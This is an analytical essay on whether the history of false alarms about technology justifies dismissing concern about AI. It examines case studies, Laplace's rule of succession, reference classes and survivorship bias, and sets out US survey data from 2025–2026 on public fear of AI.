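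It is hard to test whether alarms about nuclear war were wrong. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that unless countries agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. Governments did sign treaties, but they also kept building weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Snow was wrong to be certain, but that doesn't show that the risk was small. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The probability of reaching 2026 without one would be 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 percent. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but very weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent.

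No country or decade shows what would have happened without deterrence, hotlines, treaties and some individual good judgement. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was an error.

Even sound warnings can come to be seen as scares. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react with other substances in the body to form chemicals known to cause cancer. The US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add an ingredient that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of those chemicals. Two decades later, critics called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

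### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The nitrite case comes from Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the most systematic attempt to check whether supposed false alarms really were false. It appeared in 2013 in the second volume of *Late lessons* and builds on a 2007 article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner in *Risk Analysis*. The first volume, published in 2001, presented 14 case studies (edie, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*), all about warnings that officials had failed to act on. While preparing that volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

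Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity didn't pose that risk. For this evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national ones, and otherwise on journal articles. The cases break down as follows.

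| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

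One of the 28 real risks is the destruction of the ozone layer, which critics were still calling a false alarm in 1994.

The clearest of the four false alarms is swine flu. In early 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. Scientists found a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease had been reported, including six deaths. The evidence about *H*₀ is unusually good in this case, because four in five Americans never had the vaccine and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

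The other three cases did less harm to health. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism later found not to apply to people. They were also slow to let food producers kill germs with radiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case corn blight returned. It did, but much more mildly. Swine flu and corn blight are natural diseases, so only two of the four cases were alarms about a technology.

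Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their figures support a weaker claim. Because they were studying regulation, they did not count an alarm as false if regulators had ignored it. Their four false alarms therefore exclude the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which was false in the ordinary sense and led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. The cases they classed as uncertain may also be more likely to turn out false than true. For example, a review commissioned by the WHO found in 2024 that mobile phones were not linked to brain cancer.

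If every uncertain case and every case without regulation turned out to be a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47 out of 88. The 28 real risks would remain, so nearly a third of the 88 supposed false alarms would still have been sound warnings. The paper acknowledges that other researchers might classify some cases differently. It also suggests that companies have recruited experts to deny risks, which may partly explain why accusations of false alarm outnumber genuine false alarms.

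None of these figures measures the base rate, the share of all alarms that turn out to be false. The 88 cases include only alarms that somebody had already claimed were false, so they leave out warnings that nobody disputes and scares too trivial for anyone to write about.

### Fears about work

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economists Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace a different set of alarms from the Industrial Revolution onwards: that machines will take people's jobs, that they will make work or life less human, and that technological progress is about to run out.

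The fear that machines would take people's jobs had respectable support. David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of his time, had thought that machinery was good for everyone, but in 1821 he said he had changed his mind and that it was often very harmful to workers. Yet machines didn't cause mass unemployment. The machines of the time could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created whole industries that economists had not foreseen, in which the children of displaced weavers could find work, for example as telegraph operators.

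The Luddites are a poor symbol of this fear because, as Mokyr and colleagues show, their motives varied by region. Workers in Nottingham were mainly angry about pay and working practices. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. But the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly wanted to slow mechanization.

The general prediction failed, but many of the people who made it were right that machines would ruin them, even though their grandchildren prospered. Factories destroyed the livelihoods of handloom weavers and frame knitters fairly quickly after 1815. One estimate the economists cite puts British wages in the mid-1850s less than 30 percent above those of the 1780s. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

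Later forecasts did worse. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce might be able to produce everything people wanted. In 2025 most of that workforce was still employed. Hopeful forecasts failed too. John Maynard Keynes imagined in 1930 that people might come to work fifteen hours a week. In 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson thought that scientists had already found the most important laws of physics.

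The three economists summarised their work for a London School of Economics blog under the headline "Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed". They studied economic and moral calamities, so the headline is much broader than their evidence. They also doubted that the pattern would necessarily hold. Earlier machines could not reason, compare or read, and the economists found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time large parts of the labour market would be dislocated.

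### How popular collections choose their cases

Most people who argue from the record of past alarms probably know it through collections of old scares. The best known is the Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings whose stated purpose is to educate people about "the history of technophobia and moral panics". The site thanks its sponsors for supporting it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". Steven Pinker, the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng have endorsed it. Ng wondered whether statements about human extinction would one day appear there too.

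The collection is about technophobia and moral panics, so a warning that proved correct has no natural place in it. Louis Anslow, the curator, has written elsewhere about old alarms over pagers and telegrams and, according to Big Think's *Louis Anslow*, over crossword puzzles and graphical interfaces. If someone gathers only mistaken fears, the collection will look the same whether 95 percent or 20 percent of all past fears were mistaken.

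Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, built a timeline of past technology panics called Techlashed. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* takes nine panics from it, over writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. The article calls the historical record "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided" because all nine technologies are now part of ordinary life.

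The article's test of success, whether a technology became part of ordinary life, biases its list because people tend to give up technologies that prove too dangerous. Asbestos insulation, leaded petrol and CFC spray cans could not appear on a list of things that people still use every day. Eight of the nine items are also ways of recording or communicating, and the ninth is a bicycle. The technology analyst Sara Watson, in Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I’ll take my iPod (if I can find it)* (2026), cites the researcher Genevieve Bell's view that moral panics arise when a technology changes people's relationship to time, space and each other. Bell's idea would explain why such lists contain so many media and vehicles and so few poisons. Cashmore, in *Mediaphobia*, at least makes the restriction to media explicit by calling his timeline a history of media panics.

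In *Rise of the Luddites*, Maynard describes a common view among modern sceptics, that technology can harm people and society unless people develop it responsibly, and says that maybe this "isn't such a bad thing". He doesn't draw Dossier's conclusion himself. The European Environment Agency's case studies have the opposite bias to the popular collections. The editors chose mostly warnings that officials had wrongly ignored, so a reader who knew only those studies would think that alarms were nearly always right.

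### Critics who were right about the effect

Even the classic examples of foolish alarm may be less foolish than they look. The blogger algon33 reviews several and concludes that "the doomers were right". Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and educated people did stop learning epic poems by heart. Opponents of coffee shops thought they would undermine the social order, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Textile machines did put textile workers out of work. On this account, the critics predicted the change correctly, but later generations grew up with it and didn't see it as a loss.

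The blogger sometimes overstates the argument. For example, he gives no evidence for his claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. He also concedes that the critics got many details wrong, often predicted ruin when there was only some disruption, and missed benefits that he thinks outweighed the harms. A few rebels did meet over coffee, but critics who said it would destroy society were wrong.

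The word "wrong" is ambiguous here, because a warning contains both a prediction about what will happen and a judgement that it would be bad. Historians can check the prediction, but the judgement often changes as later generations adopt other values. For example, Victorians who said that cycling would disfigure women's faces made a false prediction. Those who said that it would let young women travel without a chaperone were right, but most people today are glad of that change. Human extinction would leave no later generation to reconsider the judgement.

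## What does the record of past alarms tell us about AI?

The historical claim uses past alarms about technology to draw a conclusion about the alarm over AI. Even if every past alarm had been false, people could still disagree about whether AI is the same kind of case, and about how confident they should be, after fifty false alarms, that the next one is false too.

### The argument from coffee

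The shortest version of the argument uses a single example. Kings and queens once feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, people now drink coffee without worry, and so AI will turn out to be safe too. According to *the doomers were right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fear of AI to fear of coffee. In 2024 Scott Alexander called this argument the "coffeepocalypse" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and tried to work out what it could prove.

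Taken literally, the argument from past false alarms proves nothing about AI. Alexander compares it to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. So he looks for more charitable readings of the argument.

One lesson of past alarms is that they sometimes turn out to be wrong. This refutes anyone who is certain that AI will be a disaster, but hardly anyone is. Alexander noticed that he had once accepted an argument of the same form from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had pointed out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how one could work. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but little else, since one example doesn't show that such mistakes are likely.

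The coffee example may be meant to remind people of other false alarms, such as those over marijuana and video games, and so suggest that most alarms prove false. Alexander replies that people can just as easily remember dangers that nobody took seriously enough, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder is useful only if false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and he doubts that anybody has shown this. Reassurances that proved wrong also belong in the count. *Don't Worry* describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to fear nuclear chain reactions, at a time when some people wondered whether uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. The samples never exploded, but American scientists built an atomic bomb within five years.

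The coffee example might also be modest evidence that the alarm about AI will prove false. Its value depends on how the speaker found it. Alexander imagines someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Finding one Russian advantage among a hundred aspects of war means almost nothing if the speaker went looking for it, and a little if the speaker picked an aspect at random and Russia happened to be ahead. People who cite coffee have usually gone looking for a false alarm.

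Alexander is a bit unfair to his opponents, since few of them think that coffee alone settles the matter. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that they are instead assuming that most threats come to nothing when the people who publicize them stand to gain from being believed. That is a better rule than one based on coffee, but it fits a company that advertises how powerful its product is, not a researcher who resigns to give a warning. Other commenters took the argument as doubt about predictions in general, which would apply equally to the prediction that AI will be safe.

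### Fifty alarms and no catastrophe

A full count would be better evidence than one example. Suppose that people have raised fifty alarms about new technology and that no catastrophe followed any of them. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. He treated every possible underlying rate, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely at the start, and then let the observations change those probabilities. After *n* cases without an exception, the chance that the next case is an exception comes to

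1 / (*n* + 2).

For fifty alarms that is 1/52, or about 1.9 percent.

Statisticians call the starting probabilities a prior. Many prefer one devised by Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 100 percent. With this prior, the formula becomes 0.5 / (*n* + 1), and the answer for fifty alarms falls to about 1 percent.

Both priors give zero probability to the hypothesis that exceptions never happen. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe a remedy that the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. He reserved a share *P* of the prior for "it never happens" and spread the rest evenly, as Laplace had. In the corrected form that Wagenmakers and his co-authors give, the chance of an exception is then

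(1 − *P*) / ((*n* + 2)(*nP* + 1)).

With *P* at one half and fifty alarms, this is 1/2,704, or about 0.04 percent.

| Past alarms, none followed by catastrophe | Laplace | Jeffreys | Haldane, *P* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0004% |

Laplace's rule therefore gives a risk about fifty times as high as Haldane's from the same fifty alarms. Haldane's figure, which appears to favour the sceptic, depends on assuming, before looking at any cases, an even chance that no technology will ever cause a catastrophe. That assumption is much of what the two sides disagree about.

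The choice of cases matters as much as the prior. Bicycles and novels could not have killed everyone even if their critics had been right, so they are not evidence about whether people survive technologies that could. If only five of the fifty alarms concerned something that might conceivably have ended civilization, Laplace's rule applied to those five gives 14 percent. Counting serious harm instead of catastrophe also raises the estimate, because serious harm has often followed a warning. Hansen and Tickner found a real risk in 28 of the 88 supposed false alarms they examined. With *s* exceptions in *n* cases, Laplace's rule becomes (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which gives 32 percent.

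Laplace's rule also leaves out everything people know about the new case except that it comes next in the series. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, the rule follows from a uniform prior and from trials that are independent and all alike. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Believing that the earth was about 5,000 years old, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises and calculated the odds of another. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident, but many of his critics ignored this. *A Natural Law of Succession* shows that the rule can give absurd results, calculating that people would need more than 110 billion millennia to become as sure that there are no elephants on Mars as Laplace was that the sun would rise.

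The figure of 1.9 percent would be the same whatever technology the fifty-first alarm concerned, so it is not an estimate of the risk from AI. It can't serve as a minimum for people who worry about AI or as a maximum for sceptics.

Even if the figure were right, it would not be reassuring. A 1-in-52 chance of killing 8 billion people is about 150 million deaths on average, roughly twice the toll of the Second World War, not counting the generations that would never be born. The risk also accumulates with each new alarm. Under Laplace's rule, a world that has survived fifty alarms has only an even chance of surviving the next fifty-one, although under Haldane's rule the chance is 99 percent.

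Alexander argues in another Astral Codex Ten post that technology is a great bet, but that nobody should stake everything even on a great bet. A society can recover from losing an ordinary gamble and take the next one. He allows exceptions to this rule, since even the first vaccination carried a tiny chance of creating a germ that killed everyone. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how small a chance has to be before people may ignore it. One in fifty is surely too large, since few people would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing.

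### When the cases are not alike

Warnings about a single growing danger should not be counted as separate trials. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) illustrates this with a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient then takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Someone counting before the last dose would have recorded three false alarms, although the doctor had given one warning about a danger that depended on the dose. Warnings about AI since Turing's in 1951 are rather similar, because they concern one technology at different levels of capability. They should count for less than the same number of failed warnings about unrelated inventions.

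But someone who keeps predicting disaster could use this defence for ever. It is fair only if they also give probabilities that others can check. Suppose the doctor had put the chance of death at 50 percent for each of the first three doses. By that estimate, the patient had one chance in eight of surviving all three, so a patient who survived would have good reason to think the doctor was exaggerating. If the doctor had said 2 percent each time, the patient's survival would have barely reduced the doctor's credibility.

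The philosopher Karl Popper identified a more general limit on what favourable evidence can do. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, explain it with two hypotheses that both imply everything anyone has observed. The evidence then raises the probability of both in the same proportion:

P(*h*₁ | evidence) / P(*h*₂ | evidence) = P(*h*₁) / P(*h*₂).

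They adapt Popper's swan example. Someone who looks at swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina, can never find out whether all swans are white or whether the swans everywhere else are black, however many white ones they see.

One hypothesis is that no technology will ever destroy humanity. Another is that none will until machines become more capable than people. Both imply that humanity would survive the bicycle, the telegraph and the early chatbots, so a thousand more false alarms of that kind would not favour either. The record therefore can't refute the claim that the danger grows over time. It doesn't support that claim either, because it fits equally well with the hypothesis that humanity is safe until machines become sufficiently advanced at something unrelated, such as toasting bread. People need some other reason to think that greater capability makes a machine dangerous.

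### Which past cases resemble AI?

In statistics, a reference class is the set of past cases used to judge a new one. AI belongs to several, and the conclusion about AI depends heavily on which one is used.

If AI is a consumer technology like television, the record is reassuring about the risk of extinction. Such products have changed how people live, and a few have poisoned their users, but none has come close to ending civilization. A chatbot that drafts letters fits this class well, but a system that carries out long tasks on its own is less like a television, which does nothing without a viewer.

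The record on weapons is grimmer. In a Palladium essay on techno-apocalypses, Ben Landau-Taylor describes how thinkers across the West came to believe after 1918 that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilization. The Second World War brought the bombing of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and then the atomic bomb. By his figures, the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Those thinkers were right that governments would build terrible weapons and use them on cities, but wrong that civilization would not survive. Someone who classes AI with weapons should therefore expect great harm, but not extinction.

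Predicted apocalypses have the longest record of any class of alarm, and none has come true. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post about how to answer people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, concedes that the argument from this record is technically valid, though weak. One weakness is that the class mixes predictions made by very different methods. A preacher's failure to find the date of the Last Judgment in scripture is no reason to doubt a chemist who calculates the loss of ozone.

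Landau-Taylor restricts the class to technological apocalypses that the public took seriously. He describes about eight before AI, from air war to global warming. If all eight failed to happen, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 10 percent chance of happening. But some of the eight haven't clearly failed. Three, for example, concern the effects of nuclear war, and nobody has fought one since both sides had the bomb.

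People who worry about AI often prefer to compare it to the arrival of a more capable species. Many large animals died out after humans reached Australia, the Americas and New Zealand, and the Neanderthals disappeared within thousands of years of modern humans reaching Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much of this humans caused, but on this comparison the chance of disaster looks high. But the examples are selective, since dogs, rats and wheat have flourished alongside people. People also design AI systems and can try to make them safe, which the extinct species could not do with humans. Anyone who uses this comparison has already assumed the point in dispute, that AI systems will pursue their own ends at humanity's expense.

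No formula picks the right reference class. It seems sensible to group technologies by the features that would make a catastrophe possible, such as the capacity to do harm on that scale and people's inability to stop it once it has started. Bicycles have neither feature, hydrogen bombs have the first, and an engineered germ might have both. But each added condition leaves fewer cases, and with only a handful, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. After four cases without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 17 percent chance of one in the next case, and Haldane's gives 3 percent.

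### Nobody could have recorded an extinction

If a past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. People who look back will therefore find a history without human extinction, whether the risk was small or large. Suppose that each of fifty technologies had carried a 10 percent chance of extinction. Humanity would have survived them all only about once in 200 attempts, but in that case its historians would still have found no extinctions. Evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. If survivors are bound to find no extinctions, they can't infer the size of the risk from finding none.

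Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning works. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He has excellent grounds for thinking that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, humanity's survival is strong evidence against a 10 percent risk from each technology. One reply is that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could compare the result with what he expected, whereas nobody was outside human history to predict how it would go.

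The sceptic doesn't need to win that dispute. Technologies capable of killing everyone would presumably sometimes kill a tenth or a half of humanity instead, and the survivors would remember it. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, and no disaster caused by technology has killed a larger share since. This is evidence that the risk has been low so far, unless dangerous technologies tend to cause only minor harm before they cause extinction.

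Survivorship bias also can't explain most of the failed alarms, because they predicted disasters that many people would have survived. If Ehrlich had been right about famine, for example, billions of people would have lived to confirm it. So the sceptic can leave out predictions of extinction and still have a long list of intelligent people whose arguments that disaster was coming turned out to be wrong.

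### How large a discount do arguments for doom deserve?

That list gives sceptics a stronger argument than the example of coffee does. They can say that plausible chains of reasoning often end in false predictions of disaster, and that the argument about AI is another such chain.

Landau-Taylor argues that popular predictions of apocalypse usually start from a claim that is sound within its assumptions, then leap from "possible in principle" to "soon" and pass over the practical difficulties. For instance, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole earth would kill everyone outside a shelter, but the weather spreads fallout far too unevenly to cover the globe. He sees the same leap in work on AI, such as a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who admitted to assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. He wants an argument that covers every step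 before he believes the latest prediction.

His argument is mathematically sound up to a point. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90 percent likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is 59 percent. If steps that seem 90 percent likely to hold are really only 70 percent likely, the probability drops to 17 percent. In a later survey of AI risk scepticism, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a critic who says that AI threatens humanity only if many conditions hold, and that the failure of any one "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it grows more complex, which doesn't answer the point about multiplying probabilities. It would be better to reply that a catastrophe might happen in several ways, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the others.

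For that reason, the chance of a catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe | unsound),

where "sound" means that a given argument for doom is correct. Suppose that a sound argument would make a catastrophe 50 percent likely. If fifty earlier arguments for technological doom had all failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1-in-52 chance of being sound, and the first part of the sum would be about 1 percent. That is a fiftyfold discount, roughly the most that fifty failures can justify unless someone begins with a prior like Haldane's. The real record is more mixed. If about a third of serious warnings hold up, as in Hansen and Tickner's cases, the discount is only threefold, which leaves about 17 percent.

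The discount for extinction from AI should probably be closer to fifty than to three, because nobody can yet study a superintelligent machine the way scientists studied leaded petrol and CFCs. A detailed story about how AI kills everyone should get a larger discount than the general claim that it might, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to be true.

Even dividing Hubinger's 10 percent by fifty would leave 0.2 percent, or one chance in 500. That discount is probably too large, because someone who says 10 percent rather than 90 may already have allowed for the possibility that the argument is wrong.

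The second part of the sum remains when an argument fails. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for moving from "nobody can predict how AI will go" to "it will be fine". Reassuring arguments can also be wrong, so we should discount them too. Landau-Taylor asks people who predict doom to spell out every step of their argument, but he doesn't examine what the technology of 2026 can do before saying that it "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilization. He does accept that the power to destroy grows over time, and that the record can't show whether the danger is five years away or five hundred.

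Readers should also apply the discount only once, however many critics mention it. In another Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander imagines an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Advisers who always say that it isn't erupting are right 99.9 percent of the time, so successive queens promote them over colleagues who study the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm. After five hundred years, only advisers who always say no are left, and they miss the eruption. A queen learns no more from ten of them than from one, because they all follow the same rule. Likewise, the critics of September 2026 who cited only past alarms count as one piece of evidence. Vermeer's work on what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone is a separate piece, because he and his colleagues examined the danger itself.

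## Is fear of AI a phobia, and does its origin matter?

Calling fear of AI a phobia is a claim about its cause, which surveys can partly test. If the fear is a phobia, it should fade as people learn about AI and use it, and it should be rare among the people who build AI. It should also be a reaction to the technology's newness, so people should dislike AI in general and not just the uses that might hurt them. Surveys show that users and experts are more positive about AI than other people, which fits this explanation. But many people's fears are quite specific, and experts who know the arguments about catastrophe tend to worry more.

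### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists were measuring fear of computers decades before today's chatbots. On the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, which Robert Heinssen and colleagues published in 1987, people rate how strongly they agree with 19 statements. One is about avoiding computers because they are unfamiliar and intimidating, and another is about hesitating to use a computer for fear of making a mistake the user can't correct. A high score comes close to what most people mean by technophobia.

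The newer scales for AI cover a wider mix of fears. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang's AI Anxiety Scale has 21 statements in four groups: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, losing control of it or seeing people misuse it, and finding humanlike robots creepy. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues published a five-statement scale in 2021. Its statements are about fearing AI, trusting it, and expecting it to benefit humankind, destroy humankind, or cause many job losses.

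These scales measure how afraid someone is, not how dangerous AI is. Someone who agrees that AI will destroy humankind gets a higher fear score whether the opinion comes from a film or from twenty years of research. Jacob Coxon, who trained language models for a living, would presumably score very low on fear of learning to use AI and very high on fear of losing control of it.

In German and Chinese samples, Sindermann and colleagues found more fear of AI among people high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions. This gives the psychological claim some support. However, the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway found that people who distrust corporations also have more negative attitudes to AI. That distrust is relevant because corporations decide how to build AI and when to release it, and it is different from a fear of novelty.

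### Do people who use AI fear it less?

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, state the prediction about knowledge and use most directly. They propose that people are more likely to see AI as an existential threat if they have little contact with it, don't understand its limits and see a lot of negative coverage. They also blame films, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Ex Machina* (2015), and recommend better education about AI.

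The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has survey figures that test part of this. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, its pollsters asked 1,320 American adults how often they had used AI in the past month, and whether its impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both. They also asked about its impact on particular areas of life. Heavy users are people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

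| Share expecting a negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

General pessimism about AI falls steeply with use, as the phobia claim predicts, but fear for jobs and privacy hardly changes. This may be because people can see for themselves whether AI helps them learn, but using a chatbot tells them little about who keeps their data or whether their employer will need them in five years. It also tells them little about the risk of extinction, though Annenberg didn't ask about that fear.

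Even the steep fall in general pessimism may not show that use reduces fear, because people who dislike AI are less likely to use it. It would help to follow people who took up AI and see whether they became more hopeful. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents twice, in the spring and the summer, but published only the overall change. The share expecting a negative impact went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error.

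Age is a bigger problem for the phobia claim. If people feared AI because it was unfamiliar, older adults should be more afraid, since fewer of them use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 34 percent of adults aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past month, compared with 15 percent of those under 30. But 30 percent of the older group expected a negative impact, compared with 47 percent of the younger group.

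Evidence on how attitudes change over time is mixed. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent in November. If familiarity calms people, attitudes should have improved. But Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that they worsened most among young adults. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. It also finds that the heaviest users are the most optimistic.

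### Do people fear the novelty or the harm?

Most adults are open to AI in medicine, which they presumably would not be if they simply disliked new technology. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16 percent expected a negative one. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people whom they would want to read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 81 percent wanted both, 14 percent wanted a human alone, and 3 percent wanted AI alone.

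People often mention concrete fears about AI. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but his fear of losing income didn't depend on the film. The Foundation for American Innovation found that voters worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

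Medicine, however, was the exception among the thirteen areas Annenberg asked about in its two surveys. In the other twelve, more people expected harm than benefit. Although American companies make many of the best systems, 43 percent expected AI to hurt the United States in its competition with China, and only 5 percent expected it to help. This consistency suggests that a general dislike of AI influences people's answers about particular effects. That dislike could still come from distrust of the companies. In a CBS News (2026) poll from 13 to 15 May, 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, though 71 percent thought they were also trying to make scientific and medical advances.

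### Did opinion change in September 2026?

Surveys about the pace of AI don't show that the public had become much more alarmed by September 2026, although the critics who saw a panic that month assumed it had. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February said "too quickly", 2 percent "too slowly" and 19 percent "at about the right pace". The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon resigned, and 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The comparison is rough because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll did.

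Most Americans evidently believed that AI could threaten humanity's survival long before anyone diagnosed a panic about Coxon. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported that 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. About three in four thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. After Coxon's resignation, the pollster David Shor found that 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure does not show that fear of extinction has declined.

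Attention to AI did increase. Shor, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, said AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. By the midterm elections in November, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). So in September many Americans seem to have started paying attention to a danger they already believed in. That is consistent with Lichtenberg's availability cascade, but also with a response to the summer's incidents.

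The size of the majority depends partly on the wording. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports a figure of 71 percent from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose careful development that manages the risks over rapid development that keeps America ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Voters content with the present pace had to pick one of these two options, and it is hard to object to development described as "careful".

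Wanting to slow AI down is also different from wanting to stop it. Mowshowitz repeats a claim that combines the two, that nearly 8 in 10 Americans favour "slowing or stopping" AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to end it. Most also worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. People with a phobia usually want to avoid what they fear, but these respondents wanted AI for medicine and for competition with China, under tighter control.

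### Are the experts calmer?

The best evidence for the phobia claim is a comparison Pew published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Forty-seven percent of the experts said they felt more excited than concerned, compared with 11 percent of the public.

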